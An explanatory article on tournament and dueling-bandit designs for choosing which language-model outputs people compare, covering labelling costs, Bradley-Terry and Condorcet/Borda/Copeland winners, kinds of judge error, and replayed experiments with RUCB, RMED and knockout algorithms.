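# Tournament and comparison designs for choosing which model outputs people judge

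## Comparing outputs in pairs: goals, tournament formats and kinds of error

A comparison design is a rule that sets which items a judge sees, in which pairs and in what order. Chess tournaments and football leagues use such rules. AI developers need them because people can judge only a small share of what language models produce, and somebody has to choose that share. The judge is whoever makes a comparison, normally a person, although many experiments use a language model or a simulation instead. The budget is the number of comparisons the developer can pay for. Some designs fix every pair in advance, while an adaptive design uses the results so far to choose the next pair.

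Developers use human judgments in both training and evaluation. In training, they commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which predicts which of two outputs people would prefer. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In evaluation, people compare the outputs of finished models to establish which model is better, or how close a model comes to a human professional.

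### The price of a judgment

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one human preference label costs a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from a language model costs less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports similar costs of about $1.30 for a human-labelled example and one to two cents for an example that language models both write and label. The ratio for its helpfulness task is roughly 130 to 1.

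Those prices are for crowdworkers. Experts cost far more, up to $500 an hour for an oncologist according to *Metric Match* (2026). Long outputs also take time to judge, whoever reads them. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed about seven minutes to say which of two long responses was better. The most time-consuming example is GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that each comparison took an expert over an hour on average. They sampled each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade every sample, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. If each comparison took a separate hour, evaluating one model would take one person about a year of full-time work.

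Leaving the judging to a language model sometimes works well. Banerjee and colleagues found that, at every budget where they trained on both (up to $1,000), synthetic labels produced models at least as good as human labels did, though a language model did the final scoring. But automated judges can be wrong in ways that more judging will not reveal. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge for freelance projects, which its developers had calibrated on older AI models. Human evaluators accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.3% of Opus 4.8's, while the automated judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8%. It still put the models in nearly the right order, so it was usable for ranking, but its acceptance rates were far too high. The RLHF textbook's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy with little bias, and synthetic data is the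 reverse. Collecting more judgments reduces noise but not bias, which is a reason to keep people involved in the judging and to choose the comparisons they make carefully.

### Why compare instead of score

In a pairwise comparison, a person judges which of two outputs is better, so people don't need to share a rating scale. If they instead gave each output a mark out of ten, some would mark more harshly than others, and each person's standard would drift over a day.

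Comparing pairs also tends to be faster and more accurate than scoring. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments with 100 crowdworkers each, on tasks such as estimating the areas of circles, the distances between cities and the ages of people in photographs. Each worker either gave numbers or compared pairs. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted mistakes. For city distances, the error was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for converted numbers; for circles, it was 6% and 18%. Direct comparison had lower error and took less time in all seven tasks. The gap in error was smallest, 29% against 31%, for rating advertising taglines, the task closest to judging a model's prose. Taglines have no true answer, so "error" there meant disagreement between workers.

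Later work with experts on richer material supports the same conclusion, with some qualifications. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. Each lawyer alternated from task to task between scoring an answer against an expert-written rubric and comparing answers in pairs. Comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes and scoring took 4.73. Single comparisons favoured the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores. The gap was much larger when judgments were pooled over lawyers, with a mean rank correlation with the intended order of 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores.

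However, the better answers were also longer. When returning lawyers judged pairs in which the weaker answer was now the longer one, Yang and colleagues estimated that about 66% of the original preference above chance was associated with length. Length may be part of good legal work or a shortcut that hurried readers take, and the data can't fully separate these explanations.

Comparing outputs also improves agreement between judges, though the gain varies widely. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked the same experts to rate and to compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement (Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect) was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The gain was smaller for the professional translators in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025). Their agreement on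 Chinese-to-English translations was 0.218 when they marked errors in one translation at a time and 0.238 when they picked the better of two. For English to German, it was 0.235 and 0.240. Picking the better translation also cost about a third less than marking errors.

A comparison yields only one bit of information, so it doesn't show how strongly the judge prefers one output to the other. Shah and colleagues found that, under standard statistical models, the average squared error of both comparisons and direct scores shrinks like dσ²/n, where d is the number of items, n is the number of judgments and σ is the noise in those judgments. Comparisons are therefore more accurate only if their noise is low enough to make up for the missing information. Shah and colleagues advise trying both methods first on a few items with known answers.

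Whitfill (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, extends the objection by proving that no algorithm using comparisons alone can systematically recover the model people most prefer. Suppose one model corrects a factual error on one prompt and another model has the nicer style on a second prompt. Each model wins once, and the comparisons don't show which win matters more. Whitfill proposes asking people how much they would pay for the better response. Zhao and colleagues instead anchored their scale with paintings on which the experts' ratings agreed. GDPval compares every model with the work of a human professional, which also provides a fixed point. These limits don't make comparisons a bad way to rank outputs, but a ranking alone doesn't show how much better one output is than another.

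### Four goals

Which pairs are worth a judge's time depends on what the developer wants to know.

The simplest goal is to find the best item, such as the best of several answers to send to a user or the best of several models to release. If the judge never errs, n − 1 comparisons are enough to find the best of n items, and no method can guarantee finding it with fewer, because every other item has to lose at least once. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes a pure search for the best option from the case in which an algorithm has to find good options while already using them. The second case arises in a live service, where each comparison shows two outputs to a real user, so comparing two poor outputs does some harm even if the result is informative.

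Ranking all the items takes more comparisons than finding the best one. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues, 2016) treats selection and sorting as separate problems because sorting needs on the order of n log n comparisons even with a perfect judge. Sixteen outputs have about 21 trillion possible orders, so it takes at least 45 yes-or-no answers to guarantee finding the right one.

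A developer who worries about harmful behaviour may care only about the worst output. In principle, finding it is the same as finding the best with every verdict reversed, but a design built for one end of the ranking makes few comparisons at the other. In a 16-output knockout with a perfect judge, the worst output is among the eight first-round losers, but the knockout eliminates all eight without comparing them with each other. Seven more comparisons among them would find it.

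Gathering data to train a reward model is a different aim, because the outputs in the pool matter only as training data. The reward model has to predict people's preferences about outputs that don't exist yet. A flawless ranking of 16 answers to one question could be a poor training set, and 8 comparisons spread over 8 questions could be a better one. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) tested several tournament formats with simulated judges. They note that their methods rank a pool and so help to assemble training pairs, but don't replace the reward model that generalises from those pairs.

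### Whole models and single outputs

The items in a tournament can be whole models or single outputs, and the statistics differ even though the vocabulary is the same. Two models can be compared many times, with a new prompt and a new judge each time, and each result adds evidence about which model is better overall. When the same two outputs are compared again, the text stays the same and only the judge can change.

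*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares Chatbot Arena with a typical reward-modelling dataset. In Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two models, 130 models had played more than 1.7 million matches, over 26,000 each on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each output appears in only one comparison, so N outputs yield N/2 comparisons. That is far too few to estimate a separate score for every output, so the reward model shares information between similar outputs.

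Sun and colleagues also attribute the randomness in a comparison of fixed outputs to the choice of who is asked. They treat each person's answer on a given pair as settled by the outputs' real merits and that person's leanings. Under this assumption, learning more about a pair would require asking more people, because the same person would always give the same answer.

### Three formats, worked through with 16 outputs

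In a round-robin, every item is compared with every other item once. In a knockout, items are compared in pairs, the losers are eliminated, and the winners are paired again until one remains. In Swiss rounds, a format from chess, every item stays in for a fixed number of rounds, and in each round it is compared with another item that has a similar record so far.

| Format | Comparisons for n items | For 16 | For 100 |
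|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | n(n − 1)/2 | 120 | 4,950 |
| Knockout | n − 1 | 15 | 99 |
| Swiss rounds | n/2 per round | 32 in four rounds | 50 per round |

*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) calls a full round-robin, in which every annotator compares every pair, the best choice for almost all applications if cost doesn't matter, but adds that most of those comparisons barely improve the ratings. Cost usually leads researchers to compare only some of the pairs. Song and colleagues thought it impractical to compare all their translation systems and chose five pairs per language. Zhao and colleagues used 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category of painting.

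If the judge never errs, all three formats find the best of 16 outputs, but they differ in what else they show. The round-robin gives the complete order. The knockout shows little beyond the winner. Even the losing finalist may not be second best, because the second-best output may have lost to the winner in the first round. Four Swiss rounds group the outputs by number of wins, with one output on four wins, four on three, six on two, four on one, and one on none. The output with no wins is the worst, which the knockout would not show.

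Suppose the judge sometimes errs, so that the best of sixteen outputs beats each rival with probability 0.7, independently each time, and the other fifteen are equally good. The best output must win four matches to win the knockout, which happens with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. A worse output therefore wins about three times in four. The organiser can make this less likely by repeating each match and taking the majority result.

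Formats that use the same number of comparisons can differ in how often they select the best output. Acharya and colleagues also describe sequential selection, in which the current winner stays on and meets a new output each time. Like the knockout, it uses 15 comparisons, but if the best output enters early, it may have to win as many as 15 matches. Averaged over a random order of entry, its chance of finishing as the winner is only about 0.15. The knockout does better because no output has to win more than four matches.

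In the round-robin, the best output can lose a match and still finish first. On average it wins 15 × 0.7 = 10.5 matches. Each rival averages 0.3 wins against the best output and 7 from its other fourteen matches, or 7.3 in all. But with fifteen rivals, one of them often wins far more than its average. By a rough calculation, with ties broken by lot, the best output finishes first a little under half the time. The round-robin is therefore about twice as likely as a knockout to pick the right winner, but it takes eight times as many comparisons.

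Swiss rounds fall between the two. The best output still has only a 0.24 chance of winning all four matches, but it stays in after a defeat. Exactly five outputs finish with three or more wins, and the best output has a 0.65 chance of being among them. After 32 comparisons, the developer can shortlist these five and use the rest of the budget on them.

### What "best" means

The example took for granted that one output is the best. The usual way to make this precise is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item i a single score s_i and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

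P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Equal scores give each output an even chance of winning, and a difference of 0.85 gives the higher-scoring one a 0.7 chance. The scores also determine the probabilities for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then under the model A beats C with probability 0.84. A developer can therefore rank many items from a fraction of the possible pairs, but the ranking can mislead if preferences don't follow the formula.

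Pairwise win probabilities don't always fit a single set of Bradley-Terry scores. For example, output A might beat B and C with probability 0.51 each, while B beats C with probability 0.99. Under Bradley-Terry, A would have to beat C at least 99% of the time, because it is slightly better than B. No set of scores fits these probabilities, and more than one output could reasonably be called best.

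A is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other item more than half the time. But B has the higher Borda score, which is an item's chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. B's score is (0.49 + 0.99)/2 = 0.74, and A's is 0.51. Jamieson and colleagues, who give a more extreme version of the example, think it is clear that the item in B's position should win, since it is far better than nearly every other item and loses only narrowly to one.

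Ranking by Borda score can take far fewer comparisons, which is a practical argument for it. If A beats B 51% of the time, it takes several thousand comparisons between them to establish that the rate is above 50%. Comparing each output with a few dozen random rivals will usually show that B has the higher Borda score.

However, an item's Borda score depends on which other items are in the pool. Adding more outputs as weak as C moves B's score towards 0.99. If C is removed, A leads B by 0.51 to 0.49. People who see only A and B still slightly prefer A, but whoever chooses the pool has some influence over the Borda winner.

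A Condorcet winner may also fail to exist. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no output beats all the others. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, note that such cases occur regularly in search engine data, and that an algorithm built to find a Condorcet winner may then never reach a decision. They instead use the Copeland score, the share of rivals that an item beats more than half the time. In the earlier three-output example, A scores 1, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0. Some item always has the highest Copeland score, though several may share it, and beating a rival 51% of the time counts as much as beating it 99% of the time. A highest Borda score also always exists, as Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026) note in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*. If Bradley-Terry holds, all these definitions pick the same item.

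Counting wins in a single round-robin estimates Borda scores, because an item's expected number of wins is its Borda score times the number of rivals. Estimating Copeland scores requires repeating each pair enough times to tell whether the probability that one item beats the other is above or below one half.

### Four kinds of error

The calculations for 16 outputs assumed independent errors, meaning that each time a pair is compared, the chance of error is the same and doesn't depend on earlier answers. Repeating the comparison and taking the majority answer therefore makes the result more likely to be right. Independent errors are the easiest kind to handle, and most simulations assume them.

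A persistent error is one that recurs when the comparison is repeated. If a reader misunderstands a technical answer, paying them to judge the same pair again will probably produce the same mistake.

Correlated errors are mistakes that several judges, or several comparisons, tend to share. If most readers favour the longer answer regardless of its quality, adding readers makes the result more consistent but not more accurate.

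High agreement is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If every verdict were a choice between two outputs, with no ties, and the experts were equally reliable and erred independently, each would be right about 82% of the time. If they share a bias, their accuracy could be much lower, and the agreement rate alone would not reveal this.

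Adversarial errors are the worst case. Acharya and colleagues define a comparator that is right whenever two items differ by more than some threshold, but may give the most damaging answer when they are closer than that. In the milder version, all its answers are fixed before the tournament begins, while in the harsher one each answer can depend on the earlier matches. Few real judges are trying to do harm, but a design that works with this comparator also works with any pattern of errors on close pairs. The guarantee does not cover a voter who will vote for a favourite even when it is plainly worse.

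## Dueling bandits searching for the best text-generation system

Most adaptive designs assume that errors are independent, so that each repeat of a comparison adds new information. Dueling bandits are a large family of such designs. Researchers first tested them mainly on search engines, to find out which of several ranking methods users prefer. In *Active Evaluation*, Mohankumar and Khapra (2022) tested 13 dueling-bandit algorithms on text generation to see how many human comparisons each needs to find the best of several systems for the same task, such as Finnish-to-English translation.

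This test of the idea used old systems (the translation systems date from 2015 and 2016). It found that adaptive algorithms can greatly reduce the number of human judgments needed, but in some cases an adaptive algorithm did worse than comparing every pair equally often.

### The dueling-bandit problem

The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In the original bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to work out which one pays best while playing them. In the dueling version, an algorithm picks two options in each round and learns only which one won, without seeing a payout from either.

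Each pair of options i and j has a fixed, unknown probability p_ij that i beats j, and p_ij + p_ji = 1. In *Replicable Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026) state the usual assumption that i wins each comparison with j with probability p_ij, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

Mohankumar and Khapra treat text-generation systems as the options in a dueling bandit problem. The algorithm selects two systems, and a person compares their outputs for a randomly chosen input, then picks the better one or declares a tie. The algorithm must find the Condorcet winner, the system that beats each of the others more than half the time.

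### Regret and identification

Regret measures the harm done by showing weak outputs to the users of a live service. Let ε_i be the probability that the best system beats system i, minus one half. Comparing i with j then adds (ε_i + ε_j)/2 to the regret. If the best system beats a close rival 55% of the time and each weak system 90% of the time, comparing the best system with itself adds 0, comparing it with the close rival adds 0.025, and comparing two weak systems adds 0.4.

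When a developer pays people to evaluate systems before release, there are no users to protect from poor outputs. Every comparison costs the same, and the aim is to find the best system with as few comparisons as possible, a problem researchers call best-arm identification. In the usual version, the algorithm determines when to stop, and the probability that its answer is wrong must be at most δ.

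An algorithm can rule a system out by showing that any one other system beats it. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, use this fact to prove a lower bound on the cost of identification. If all comparisons cost the same, the expected number is at least

ln(1/4δ) × Σ 1/d_m

The sum runs over every system except the best, and d_m measures how clearly system m loses to the opponent that beats it by the widest margin. If m wins a share p of its comparisons with that opponent, then d_m = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)). With a 5% chance of error, a system that loses 60–40 adds about 80 comparisons to the minimum, while one that loses 52–48 adds about 2,000. A single close contender can therefore require as many comparisons as 25 weaker systems.

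Deb and colleagues point out that algorithms with low regret also spend most of their rounds on near-ties, because comparing two good options adds little regret. This overlap helps explain why an algorithm designed to minimize regret can also be good at identifying the best system. The two aims conflict once the best system is fairly clear, because the way to minimize regret is then to keep comparing that system with itself, which would waste money if people were paid to do it.

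### How RUCB chooses a pair

RUCB (Relative Upper Confidence Bound) is one of the simpler algorithms in the test. It keeps a count of wins for every pair and repeats these steps:

1. Work out an upper bound on each win rate. If i has won w of its n comparisons with j, the bound after t comparisons in total is u_ij = w/n + √(α ln t / n). The second term allows for bad luck and shrinks as the pair meets more often. Mohankumar and Khapra set α to 0.51.
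2. Choose a candidate. A system could still be the Condorcet winner if its upper bound is at least one half against every rival. RUCB draws one such system at random, and if one of them was recently the only candidate, it gets a half chance.
3. Choose the candidate's strongest challenger, meaning the rival with the highest upper bound against it. A person compares the two, and RUCB updates the counts.

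Suppose people have made 100 comparisons among three systems. A has beaten B 24 to 16 and C 30 to 10, and B has beaten C 12 to 8. C has won 25% of its comparisons with A, and the allowance for bad luck is 0.24, so its upper bound is 0.49. Because this is just below one half, C is no longer a candidate. B has won 40% of its comparisons with A, so its upper bound is 0.64, and both A and B remain candidates. Whichever one RUCB draws, the other is its strongest challenger, so the next comparison is A against B.

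RUCB never drops C permanently, because ln t keeps growing. If A and C aren't compared again, C becomes a candidate again after about 135 comparisons. This gives a good system that had an unlucky start another chance, but it also means some further comparisons with weak systems.

### What RMED does differently

RUCB checks each pairing separately, so a system stays in contention until one rival has clearly beaten it. RMED (Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence) adds up the evidence from all the rivals a system is losing to. If the system has won a share p of its n comparisons with such a rival, that rival adds n × d to the total, where d is calculated as in the lower bound above. RMED then selects systems whose total is still small enough to be the Condorcet winner, and usually pairs them with the current leader.

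The difference matters for a system that loses to many opponents without losing heavily to any. Suppose there are six systems, people have made 1,000 comparisons, and one system has lost 60–40 to each of the other five. Its upper bound against each of them is 0.59, so it is still a RUCB candidate. In RMED, each of the five records contributes about 2 units of evidence, for a total of 10.1. This exceeds the cut-off of about 8.7 (ln 1,000 plus a small allowance for the number of systems), so RMED sets the system aside for now, assuming the leader has no losing records.

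A cut-off of this size has a theoretical basis. *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends a bound by RMED's inventors. With comparisons alone, any algorithm that keeps regret low over T rounds must collect about ln T units of evidence against each weaker option, and only comparisons with better options count. Comparing a weaker option with the best one is usually the most efficient way to collect this evidence. RMED is designed to collect the required amount and little more.

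### Replaying the algorithms on old judgments

Mohankumar and Khapra tested the algorithms by replaying existing human judgments from 13 datasets, each covering 7 to 28 systems. Seven datasets were for translation into English and three were for grammar correction. The other three were for turning structured data into sentences (the E2E challenge), paraphrasing (ParaBank) and summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR).

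People made all the original judgments, but they compared texts in pairs only in the TL;DR dataset. In the others they ranked several outputs or scored each one, and the researchers converted the results into pairs. A translation annotator who ranked five outputs produced ten comparisons in one sitting. These count as ten separate judgments in the replay, although one careless reading could have affected several of them. The counts are therefore a good measure of how the algorithms differ but a less direct guide to what a developer would pay.

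Mohankumar and Khapra don't explain how the replay drew outcomes from the old judgments. It must have reused some of them, because uniform sampling, which picks every pair equally often, needed 825,211 comparisons on ParaBank, and the dataset contains only 151,148. In 7 of the 13 cases, uniform sampling needed more comparisons than the dataset contained.

In the replay, an algorithm succeeds if it names the system that won in the old data, which may not be the system people would prefer if asked many more times. ParaBank has 378 pairs of systems and about 400 judgments per pair, so each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Uniform sampling took about 2,200 comparisons per pair, which by a rough calculation suggests that the top system beat its closest rival only about 52% of the time, a margin that could be chance. The experiment fairly tests how quickly each algorithm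 finds a known answer, but a developer with real judges would not know the answer.

The researchers ran 200 replays of each algorithm on each dataset, with different random seeds, and reported the smallest number of comparisons after which the algorithm identified the right system in at least 190 of them. RMED reached this 95% standard on ParaBank after 24,132 comparisons, but this is known only in hindsight, because nothing in the algorithm shows when it has reached the standard. A developer would have to add a stopping rule, which would probably require more comparisons. The same is true of uniform sampling.

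### How many comparisons each algorithm needed

| Dataset | Systems | Uniform | RMED | RUCB | Knockout | Double Thompson Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaBank | 28 | 825,211 | 24,132 | 41,149 | 17,418 | 170,467 |
| E2E | 16 | 65,739 | 3,753 | 10,924 | 7,708 | 19,940 |
| CoNLL-2014 grammar | 13 | 61,369 | 9,364 | 19,024 | 8,055 | 18,199 |
| TL;DR | 11 | 5,893 | 1,162 | 1,647 | 4,953 | 1,354 |
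| WMT16 German–English | 10 | 3,032 | 864 | 1,636 | 3,444 | 4,654 |
| WMT15 Finnish–English | 14 | 2,837 | 1,707 | 1,655 | 5,104 | 4,850 |

RMED did best overall. On average, it needed 80% fewer comparisons than uniform sampling, though the reduction ranged from 40% on Finnish–English to 97% on ParaBank. At a dollar per comparison, the ParaBank evaluation would cost about $24,000 instead of $825,000.

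Dueling bandits save the most comparisons when there are many systems. With 28 systems, only 27 of the 378 pairs include the best one, so 93% of comparisons under uniform sampling leave it out. When Mohankumar and Khapra ran the algorithms on smaller subsets of the ParaBank systems, the number of comparisons grew quadratically with the number of systems under uniform sampling, but only linearly under RMED.

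On Finnish–English, by contrast, nine of the 13 adaptive algorithms did worse than uniform sampling. Uniform sampling needed only about 31 comparisons per pair, so the best system must have stood out clearly, and choosing pairs more cleverly could save little. Double Thompson Sampling, which draws plausible win rates at random and picks a pair that looks promising under those draws, needed 4,850 comparisons. Knockout, which repeats each match many times before it eliminates the loser, needed 5,104.

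The number of comparisons Knockout needs depends more on the accuracy its user asks for than on how close the contest is. Across all 13 datasets it needed between 3,134 and 17,418 comparisons, a much narrower range than uniform sampling's. It was therefore a poor choice for the easy Finnish–English contest but beat RMED on ParaBank. However, its performance was very sensitive to its settings, which the researchers tuned by hand on other human judgments for the same kinds of task. Most of the other algorithms ran with the settings their inventors recommend. A developer with no earlier judgments to tune on might not do as well with Knockout.

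The results for Beat the Mean, which repeatedly removes the system with the lowest average win rate, varied even more. It needed the fewest comparisons on ParaBank (10,175) and E2E (2,541), but more than a million on three other datasets. RMED needed the fewest on six of the 13 datasets. RMED, RUCB and a related algorithm called Relative Confidence Sampling were the only ones that beat uniform sampling on every dataset. For a developer who can't know in advance how closely matched the systems are, this consistency is a better reason to choose RMED than the 80% average.

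Adaptive algorithms use the last result to choose the next pair. This is a drawback when several people judge at once, because the algorithm has to choose pairs before earlier answers arrive. Mohankumar and Khapra simulated this delay on the German–English data from 2016, and the number of comparisons RMED needed hardly changed (its standard deviation across different delays was 64). Several people can therefore work in parallel without adding many comparisons.

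### Letting an automatic metric go first

In a second stage, Mohankumar and Khapra tried to replace some of the human comparisons with automatic metrics, which are programs that score texts. They mainly used two. One was Bleurt, a published metric trained on human judgments of translations. They made the other by training Electra, a small language model, to predict which of two texts a person would prefer.

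The simplest method randomly selects which pairs people compare and uses the metric's answer for the rest, which are the majority. With the Electra metric, this cut human comparisons by 73% compared with RMED alone.

A better method uses human judgment only when the metric's answer is uncertain. The researchers ran the metric 20 times on each pair of texts, switching off random parts of its network each time. If the runs gave high-confidence but conflicting answers, a person judged the pair. This method needed about 37% fewer human comparisons than random mixing.

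The third method removes weak systems before any person sees their outputs. The researchers use the metric to predict every win rate from the test data, then calculate each system's Copeland score, the share of rivals it beats. They drop any system that scores below a threshold, usually 0.8. With the Electra metric, combining this method with asking people only about uncertain pairs reduced the number of human comparisons by a further 89.5% on average. On E2E, the number fell from 3,753 to 40.

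Forty comparisons cover at most a third of the 120 pairs among 16 systems, so in that case most of the judgments came from the metric. The metric depended on earlier human work. For ParaBank, it was trained on 180,000 examples from seven other systems in the same collection, more than seven times the number of comparisons RMED needed without a metric. The 89.5% saving doesn't count this earlier work. Developers who already have such data or will reuse the metric many times do save work, but for others, training the metric could take more work than it saves.

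Removing systems early is also the riskiest of the three methods, because later human judgments can't correct a mistake. Suppose the best of 11 systems beats each of its ten rivals 51% of the time. If the metric estimates three of these win rates at slightly below 50%, the best system's Copeland score falls to 0.7 and it is eliminated before people judge any of its outputs.

To guard against this danger, Mohankumar and Khapra add a margin to each predicted win rate before counting wins, so that close contests count in a system's favor. The margin is a multiple of the metric's uncertainty, which is averaged over the test examples, so it shrinks as the test set grows. If the 20 runs vary by 0.1 on a typical example and there are 1,000 examples, the margin is less than 0.2 percentage points. That is enough to cover random variation in the metric's answers, but it would not protect a system whose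 style the metric consistently penalizes.

In the experiment, mixing in answers from inaccurate metrics sometimes raised the number of human comparisons needed. BLEU, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation, was unreliable enough to have this effect on some datasets. On the CoNLL-2014 grammar data, the combined method with Bleurt needed 9,995 human comparisons, slightly more than the 9,364 that RMED needed alone.

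The clearest warning comes from the TL;DR dataset, where all ten published metrics predicted people's choices less than half the time, which is worse than chance. Its 11 summarising systems were language models similar to GPT-3, and so the closest to today's models. The researchers left TL;DR out of the second stage, so the further saving of 89.5% is an average over the 12 datasets with older kinds of systems. Mohankumar and Khapra advise having people judge a few examples first, and using a metric only if it agrees with them clearly more often than chance. The same precaution applies to current language models, although they are much better judges than the metrics of 2022.

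### What the savings depend on

RUCB and RMED assume that a Condorcet winner exists. Kumar's thesis on the same experiments, *Active Evaluation* (2021), found one in all 13 datasets. Only five datasets met the stronger assumption of a consistent order in which every higher system beat every lower one. Only one satisfied strong transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. The Bradley-Terry model implies strong transitivity, so it would have been slightly wrong for the other 12, although sampling noise in the old judgments could account for some of the violations.

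Kumar notes that a developer can't check for a Condorcet winner before collecting the comparisons. Some algorithms, including Double Thompson Sampling, instead look for the system with the highest Copeland score, which exists even if no system beats all the others. But on ParaBank, the most efficient algorithm of this type needed 52,606 comparisons, about twice as many as RMED.

The other main assumption is that each comparison is an independent draw with a fixed win probability. This is often reasonable for whole systems, because each comparison can use a new input and a different person. Kumar also assumes that people's preferences don't change during the evaluation and that the order of the texts doesn't matter. Any of these assumptions can fail. For example, annotators may become stricter or tired, and inputs from a small test set will eventually repeat.

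An adaptive algorithm is more vulnerable to some of these failures than uniform sampling. If the first few judges dislike one system, the algorithm may stop testing it for a long time, whereas uniform sampling would keep showing it to later judges. A bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for longer answers, can lead both methods to the wrong system, and RMED would only get there in fewer comparisons. The replay could not detect either problem because it treated the old judgments as correct.

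### Tests with newer models

Gharat and colleagues ran a related test in 2026, using votes simulated from Chatbot Arena win rates for text, image generation, questions about images, and web search. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The test used different algorithms from the 2022 experiment and measured the price of running the models instead of the number of judgments.

All four sets of win rates had a Condorcet winner, which supports the main assumption behind RUCB and RMED. Two of the sets also contained cycles among the models below the winner. On questions about images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat all three. A cycle like this prevents a consistent ranking of all the models, but the best one can still be found.

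Their algorithm repeatedly estimates the win rates, works out which pairs would identify the best system at the lowest cost, and stops when the evidence is strong enough. A round-robin that spread its spending evenly over the pairs cost 3.4 times as much for text, 4.7 times as much for questions about images, and more than ten times as much for image generation and search. Almost all of the saving came from choosing informative pairs, since a version that ignored the models' prices cost only 2% to 6% more than the full algorithm. The researchers allowed a one-in-ten-billion chance of error, far stricter than the 5% of the earlier experiment, so the sums of money are a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary evaluation. Still, both this study and Mohankumar and Khapra's found that choosing pairs adaptively saves a lot when one system beats all the others.

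Deb and colleagues instead ask whether a second run of the same evaluation would show judges the same pairs. A few early results can lead two runs to choose different pairs, which makes an adaptive evaluation harder to audit. In their test, the language model Qwen3.8-27B summarised Wikipedia articles in six styles, and another copy of the model judged the summaries in the role of a humanities student. They ran each algorithm in pairs of runs with the same random seed but independent judgments. With the standard version of Beat the Mean, no two paired runs made the same sequence of comparisons. A modified version rounds its estimates so that small differences don't change the next choice, and 79.5% of its paired runs matched over 30,000 comparisons. However, the modified version needs more comparisons to settle on a winner.

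Researchers now also use dueling bandits to choose between single outputs. In *Duel-Evolve* (2026), the options are candidate answers to one problem, and a language model's own preferences replace human judgments. A Bradley-Terry model pools the results so that most comparisons involve answers that could still be the best. The assumption of fresh draws is harder to defend here because repeated comparisons of a pair use the same two texts.

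## Knockout brackets for picking one answer among many

A single wrong judgment can eliminate the best output from a knockout. Repeating each match reduces this risk. In the earlier example, the best of 16 outputs beat each rival with probability 0.7 and won the bracket with probability 0.24. If every match is a best of five, the best output's chance of winning a match rises to 0.837, and its chance of winning the bracket rises to 0.837⁴, or 0.49. The 15 matches take at most 75 comparisons, and about 61 on average if each match ends once one output has three wins. The round-robin needed 120 comparisons to give the best output about the same chance of winning.

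The organiser can do better still by using more comparisons per match in later rounds. One extra comparison per match adds eight comparisons in the first round but only one in the final, and the best output has to win its match in both rounds. With three comparisons per match in the first round, five in the second, nine in the semi-finals and thirteen in the final, the total is again 75, but the best output now wins the bracket with probability 0.55.

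These figures assume independent errors, because repeats don't correct a bias that most judges share.

### A knockout with a guarantee

Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, turned the repeated knockout into an algorithm with a proven guarantee. It is the Knockout algorithm that Mohankumar and Khapra later tested on text-generation systems. The user chooses two numbers. The first, ε, limits how far the chosen item may fall short of the best: with ε = 0.05, the best item would beat the chosen one at most 55% of the time. The second, δ, is the acceptable chance of missing that target. The algorithm then works as follows:

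1. Pair the remaining items at random.
2. Compare each pair until one item is clearly ahead, or until the match reaches a limit of ln(2/δ_i) / (2ε_i²) comparisons. Advance the item with more wins.
3. Repeat with the winners until one item remains.

In round i, ε_i is about 0.26ε/2^(i/3) and δ_i is δ/2^i, so over all rounds the ε_i total at most ε and the δ_i at most δ. The best item can therefore lose a match, but probably only to an item almost as good, and these small losses of quality total at most ε.

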